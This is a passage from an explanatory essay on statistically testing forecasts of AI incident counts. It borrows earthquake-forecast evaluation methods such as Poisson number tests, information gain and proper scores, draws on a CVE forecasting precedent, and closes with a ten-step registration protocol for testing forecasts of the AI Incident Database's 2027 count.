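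Monthly or quarterly windows show testers when a forecast went wrong and let forecasters update their forecasts, as CSEP's daily models do. But each window contains fewer events, so a test on it can detect only larger errors. If a forecast of 300 incidents for the year is split evenly, the detectable error under the Poisson distribution is 32% in a single quarter and 56% in a single month. More tests also mean more false alarms. At the 5% level, a correct forecast has up to a 19% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests and up to a 46% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests. Late entries are also a larger share of the count in recent months.

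Quarterly windows seem a reasonable compromise for AI incidents. The yearly total can determine whether a forecast passes the number test, and the four quarterly counts can help explain the result.

Pooling different kinds of harm is the AI equivalent of testing a larger region. Suppose seven kinds have equal expected counts and their rates vary independently, each with an α of 0.05. The α for the total is then 0.05/7, or about 0.007. But if all seven vary together because the same journalists and editors report them, the α for the total stays at 0.05. Pooling also hides errors in the forecast share of each kind, so testers still need to check the separate counts.

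### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

To compare forecasts with one another, CSEP uses the information gain per event. For forecasts A and B, this is

gain = (1/N) × Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (Λ_A − Λ_B) / N

where N is the number of events, λ_A and λ_B are the expected counts in the bin where each event occurred, and Λ_A and Λ_B are the two expected totals. The first term rewards A for expecting more than B where events occurred, and the second charges A for expecting more overall. A positive gain favours A.

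The hackathon team forecast 302 incidents for 2025, while a baseline that repeats the team's 2024 count would forecast 215. The team's gain over this baseline is ln(302/215) − 87/362, or about 0.10 per incident, so its forecast clearly beat the baseline even though it failed the Poisson number test.

The result changes when the kinds of harm count too. Here are the same forecasts divided into two groups, again assuming that 57% of the 362 incidents in 2025 involved malicious actors:

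| | Baseline (2024 repeated) | Team's forecast for 2025 | Count used for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 76 | 206 |
| All other harms | 132 | 223 | 156 |
| Total | 215 | 299 | 362 |

206 × ln(76/83) + 156 × ln(223/132) − (299 − 215) = −20.3

Dividing by 362 gives a gain of −0.056 per incident, so the team would have done better to copy the previous year's figures. Its forecast gained from predicting growth but lost more by predicting that growth in the wrong kinds of harm. The previous-year baseline scores better than the team's forecast as long as malicious actors accounted for more than about 48% of the incidents.

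CSEP uses a paired t-test to judge whether a gain could be due to chance. Each event gives one value of ln(λ_A / λ_B). If s is the standard deviation of these values, the 95% interval extends about 2s/√N on either side of the gain. In the example, s is 0.304 and the interval runs from −0.088 to −0.025. The interval excludes zero, so the baseline is significantly better by this test.

Brehmer and colleagues show that this test estimates the variance incorrectly. It uses only the bins where events occurred, leaves out the variation in the totals and treats the events as independent. With yearly AI totals, for example, all 362 incidents fall into the same bin, so each has the same value, ln(302/215). The standard deviation is therefore zero, and the test treats the team's advantage as certain after a single year.

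They recommend replacing it with the Diebold–Mariano test, which calculates each forecast's score for every period and examines the differences. If d is the average difference over T periods, the test statistic is

z = √T × d / σ

where σ estimates how much the differences vary and allows for correlation between nearby periods. Brehmer and colleagues tried both tests on two artificial models that were equally good by design. At each time, one model randomly took one of two real forecasts and the other took the one left over. In 400 repetitions, the Diebold–Mariano test gave nearly uniform p-values, as it should when neither model is better, but CSEP's t-test did not.

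The test needs many periods, which is a drawback for AI. According to the paper, a number in the low thousands is typically enough for the test's approximation to hold. A year of monthly AI forecasts has only twelve, so testers could report which forecast scored better but should be cautious about calling the difference significant.

### Scores that reward honest forecasts

The choice of score can affect what forecasters submit. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of 300 incidents next year and a 20% chance of 500, so their expected count is 340. If the testers use absolute error, the forecaster can expect to miss by 64 with an honest forecast of 340 but by only 40 with a forecast of 300, so they would do better to submit a number below their expected count.

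A proper score removes this incentive, because forecasters get the best score on average by submitting the distribution they believe in. For forecasts that give only an expected count, the corresponding term is a consistent score. The main example for earthquakes is the Poisson score,

S = x − y ln x

where x is the expected count, y is the observed count and lower is better. In the example, the forecaster's average score is x − 340 ln x, which is lowest when x is 340. The squared error, (x − y)², also rewards the honest answer.

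The Poisson score doesn't assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution. Brehmer and colleagues prove that information gain is a multiple of the difference between two Poisson scores, so testers can also use information gain to rank forecasts of overdispersed counts. This is a big advantage for AI incidents, since nobody knows the true spread of their counts.

The best forecast can still depend on which consistent score is used. Among five models for Italy, a weighted average of three models had the best Poisson score, while one of those three had the best squared error. Brehmer and colleagues explain this by considering people who must decide whether to take a precaution. A precaution that costs $2,000 and saves $100,000 for each event that occurs is worthwhile when the expected count is above 0.02. The squared error gives equal weight to all thresholds, whereas the Poisson score gives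 more weight to low ones. Brehmer and colleagues prefer the Poisson score for earthquakes because a damaging earthquake can justify precautions even when it is unlikely.

Taroni and colleagues found even larger disagreements between scores. In their global experiment, zero cells ruined TripleS's likelihood score in three of the four years, but it ranked first in all four under a gambling score that limits the loss from any one cell. Testers need to choose the main score in advance, because forecasters can otherwise pick the one that most favors their forecast.

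### What the California experiments found

*Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 forecasts against 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above from 2011 to 2020. The benchmark was HKJ, a model by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson that smooths the locations of past earthquakes, including small ones down to magnitude 2. HKJ had been the most informative model in the first five years of the RELM experiment.

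None of the other 21 forecasts was significantly better than HKJ, even though HKJ failed the number, space and conditional likelihood tests. All 22 failed the Poisson number test because they forecast too many earthquakes, and only a few passed when the test used negative binomial limits. The decade was unusually quiet, with fewer than half as many earthquakes as the 83 in the 1990s.

Sixteen of the forecasts were hybrids that multiplied HKJ's expected counts by a factor based on one or more other models. Their developers had fitted them to the earthquakes of the previous five years, 31 in all of California and 22 in the south. On those data, three of the hybrids had gained about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 per earthquake over HKJ, after a penalty for the extra parameters. On the new earthquakes, the same three did worse than HKJ, with gains of about −0.42, −0.71 and −0.68 per earthquake.

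Bayona and colleagues suspect that the developers fitted the hybrids to too few earthquakes. The absence of large earthquakes on known faults may also have favoured HKJ. They contrast the Californian hybrids with GEAR1, a global hybrid fitted to 1,085 earthquakes, which continued to outperform its component models over the next 651 earthquakes. The hackathon team fitted its yearly model to about fifteen totals, most of them small, so the model's success in the backtests deserves similar caution.

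The study also tried a likelihood test that is less sensitive to clusters. It scores only whether a bin contains any events, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) when the forecast expects λ events in that bin. In December 2016, three earthquakes struck the same map cell in Nevada within a day. They lowered HKJ's score by about 20 points under the usual Poisson test but by only about 6 under the new one. A similar test could prevent a batch of nearly identical deepfakes from dominating the score of an AI forecast with narrow bins.

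Daily forecasts had better results. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that about a quarter of the 27 next-day models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. Newer models and those that also used small earthquakes tended to do better. Most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods, according to the preliminary results in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023).

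Those results used 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above. According to the *Supplementary material* by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, the comparisons for magnitude 4.95 and above covered one period with 7 earthquakes and another with 6, and the information gains fluctuated wildly at first. Having 51,625 daily forecasts did not make up for the small number of large earthquakes.

The old forecasts are still useful as a benchmark. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) compared a more advanced model with all 27 of them in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*. The model had positive information gains in most periods, but not always during swarms, which are clusters without a single main earthquake.

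### A precedent in software security

Yearly forecasts of published software vulnerabilities (CVEs) are probably the closest existing parallel to forecasts of AI incident counts. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) made an early forecast easy to test by specifying which search to run on the US National Vulnerability Database and which intervals the result should fall within.

FIRST (2026) published its forecast for 2026 in February. The median is 59,427, and the 90% interval runs from the median divided by 1.98 to the median multiplied by 1.98. If the distribution is lognormal (normal on a logarithmic scale), this corresponds to an α of about 0.19, close to the 0.21 for Italian earthquakes.

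Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. A Poisson forecast of 59,427 would have a standard deviation of only 244 and would have failed long before then. Under FIRST's own interval, the forecast could still pass or fail. Gamblin counted 20,293 by the end of April. If the total reached 100,000 on the day of Abdullahi's article, the average pace since the end of April would bring it to about 117,000 by the end of the year, just below the upper limit of 117,673. If it reached 100,000 a week earlier, the projected total is about 120,400, which is above the limit.

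The result may therefore depend on small differences in how people count. FIRST names two sources of historical data and promised to update its forecast quarterly, so testers would have to specify which count they will use and which version of the forecast they are testing. Gamblin attributes a much lower forecast, 43,757, to FIRST.

FIRST checks its past forecasts and reports an average error of 7.48% for its yearly predictions for 2025. But it uses the mean absolute percentage error, which is not a consistent score for expected counts and tends to favour low forecasts. Its forecast interval for 2026 is a better basis for a test because it shows how uncertain FIRST is.

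### A protocol for AI incidents

The following protocol could test forecasts of the AI Incident Database's 2027 count if the organisers register it before 1 January.

1. **Register the question and the catalogue.** The organisers publish the rules for the frozen snapshot and the changes in reporting that would stop the test. They choose one main question, such as whether a forecast of the number and kinds of incidents beats the baseline, and one main score. The Poisson score would be suitable.

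2. **Collect complete forecasts.** Each team submits an expected count for each of the seven kinds of harm in each quarter, which makes 28 bins. It also submits 10,000 simulated yearly totals, so the testers don't have to choose a distribution for it. Each team may enter only one forecast. Otherwise, it could submit twenty and advertise the best.

3. **Register the baselines.** One baseline could repeat the 2026 count and its mix of harms, and another could add the previous year's growth. Both should use a copy of the database from before 1 January 2027, with a fixed correction for late entries. A baseline that used later data would have an unfair advantage over the forecasters.

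4. **Publish the power.** With an expected count of 628 and an α of 0.007, a one-year test can reliably detect only errors of about 26%. Detecting a 10% error would take about seven years with similar counts. The organisers should publish these figures before anybody knows the result, so that nobody mistakes a pass for proof of accuracy.

5. **Store the forecasts safely.** An independent archive records the date and keeps copies of the forecasts, the programs and the test settings in more than one place. CSEP permanently lost some of its daily forecasts through system failures, and a licensing problem ended one model's participation. Its current software offers a useful format for the settings. floatCSEP's *Evaluations Definition* describes a configuration file that names each test, its options and the reference model for comparisons.

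6. **Limit the forecasters' influence on the count.** Under Poisson limits, a forecast of 628 fails with 570 incidents but passes with 580, so ten additional entries could be enough to change the result. On average, each of the AIID's named contributors has supplied about 40 submissions. Editors should therefore not enter forecasts, and the testers should calculate the result with and without the incidents that teams declare as their own or their employers' submissions. If the two results differ, the test is inconclusive.

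7. **Decide whether to keep the forecasts secret.** A published forecast can change what happens. *Vulnerability Forecasting* invites people who search for vulnerabilities to prove it wrong by finding more than expected. A warning about AI scams might also lead companies to prevent some of them, and a useful forecast would then fail. The archive could keep the forecasts sealed until the snapshot date and publish only a digital fingerprint of each file to prove that nobody has altered it. Secrecy makes the test cleaner, but nobody can use a sealed forecast for planning. It also does nothing to stop forecasters from influencing the count themselves, so step 6 still applies.

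8. **Wait for the snapshot.** The organisers may publish quarterly progress, but they don't declare a pass or failure early. If they checked repeatedly and stopped at the first failure, they would reject too many correct forecasts. Teams may submit updated forecasts for later quarters, which the testers score separately.

9. **Run the tests with a correction for their number.** Two independent tests at the 5% level would together reject a correct forecast nearly 10% of the time. Bayona and colleagues simulated 1,000 earthquake catalogues and found that the space and conditional likelihood tests gave closely related results (a correlation of 0.86), while the number test was almost independent of both. They therefore counted the three as two tests and also reported results at the 2.5% level. An AI test could use the same level for the number and conditional likelihood tests. Comparing many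 teams with a baseline requires a further correction. If twenty teams were no better than the baseline and their results were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significantly better at the 2.5% level. Dividing that level by twenty reduces the chance to about 2.5%.

10. **Publish the verdict and everything behind it.** The report includes every forecast, even those whose authors would prefer to withdraw them, together with δ1, δ2, the conditional likelihood result and the information gain over each baseline. A forecast that fails a consistency test but beats the baselines should remain in use until somebody produces a better one. One that passes but doesn't beat them offers users no reason to prefer it. The organisers also release the snapshot and the code, so that others can repeat the calculations and use the forecasts as a benchmark for later models.
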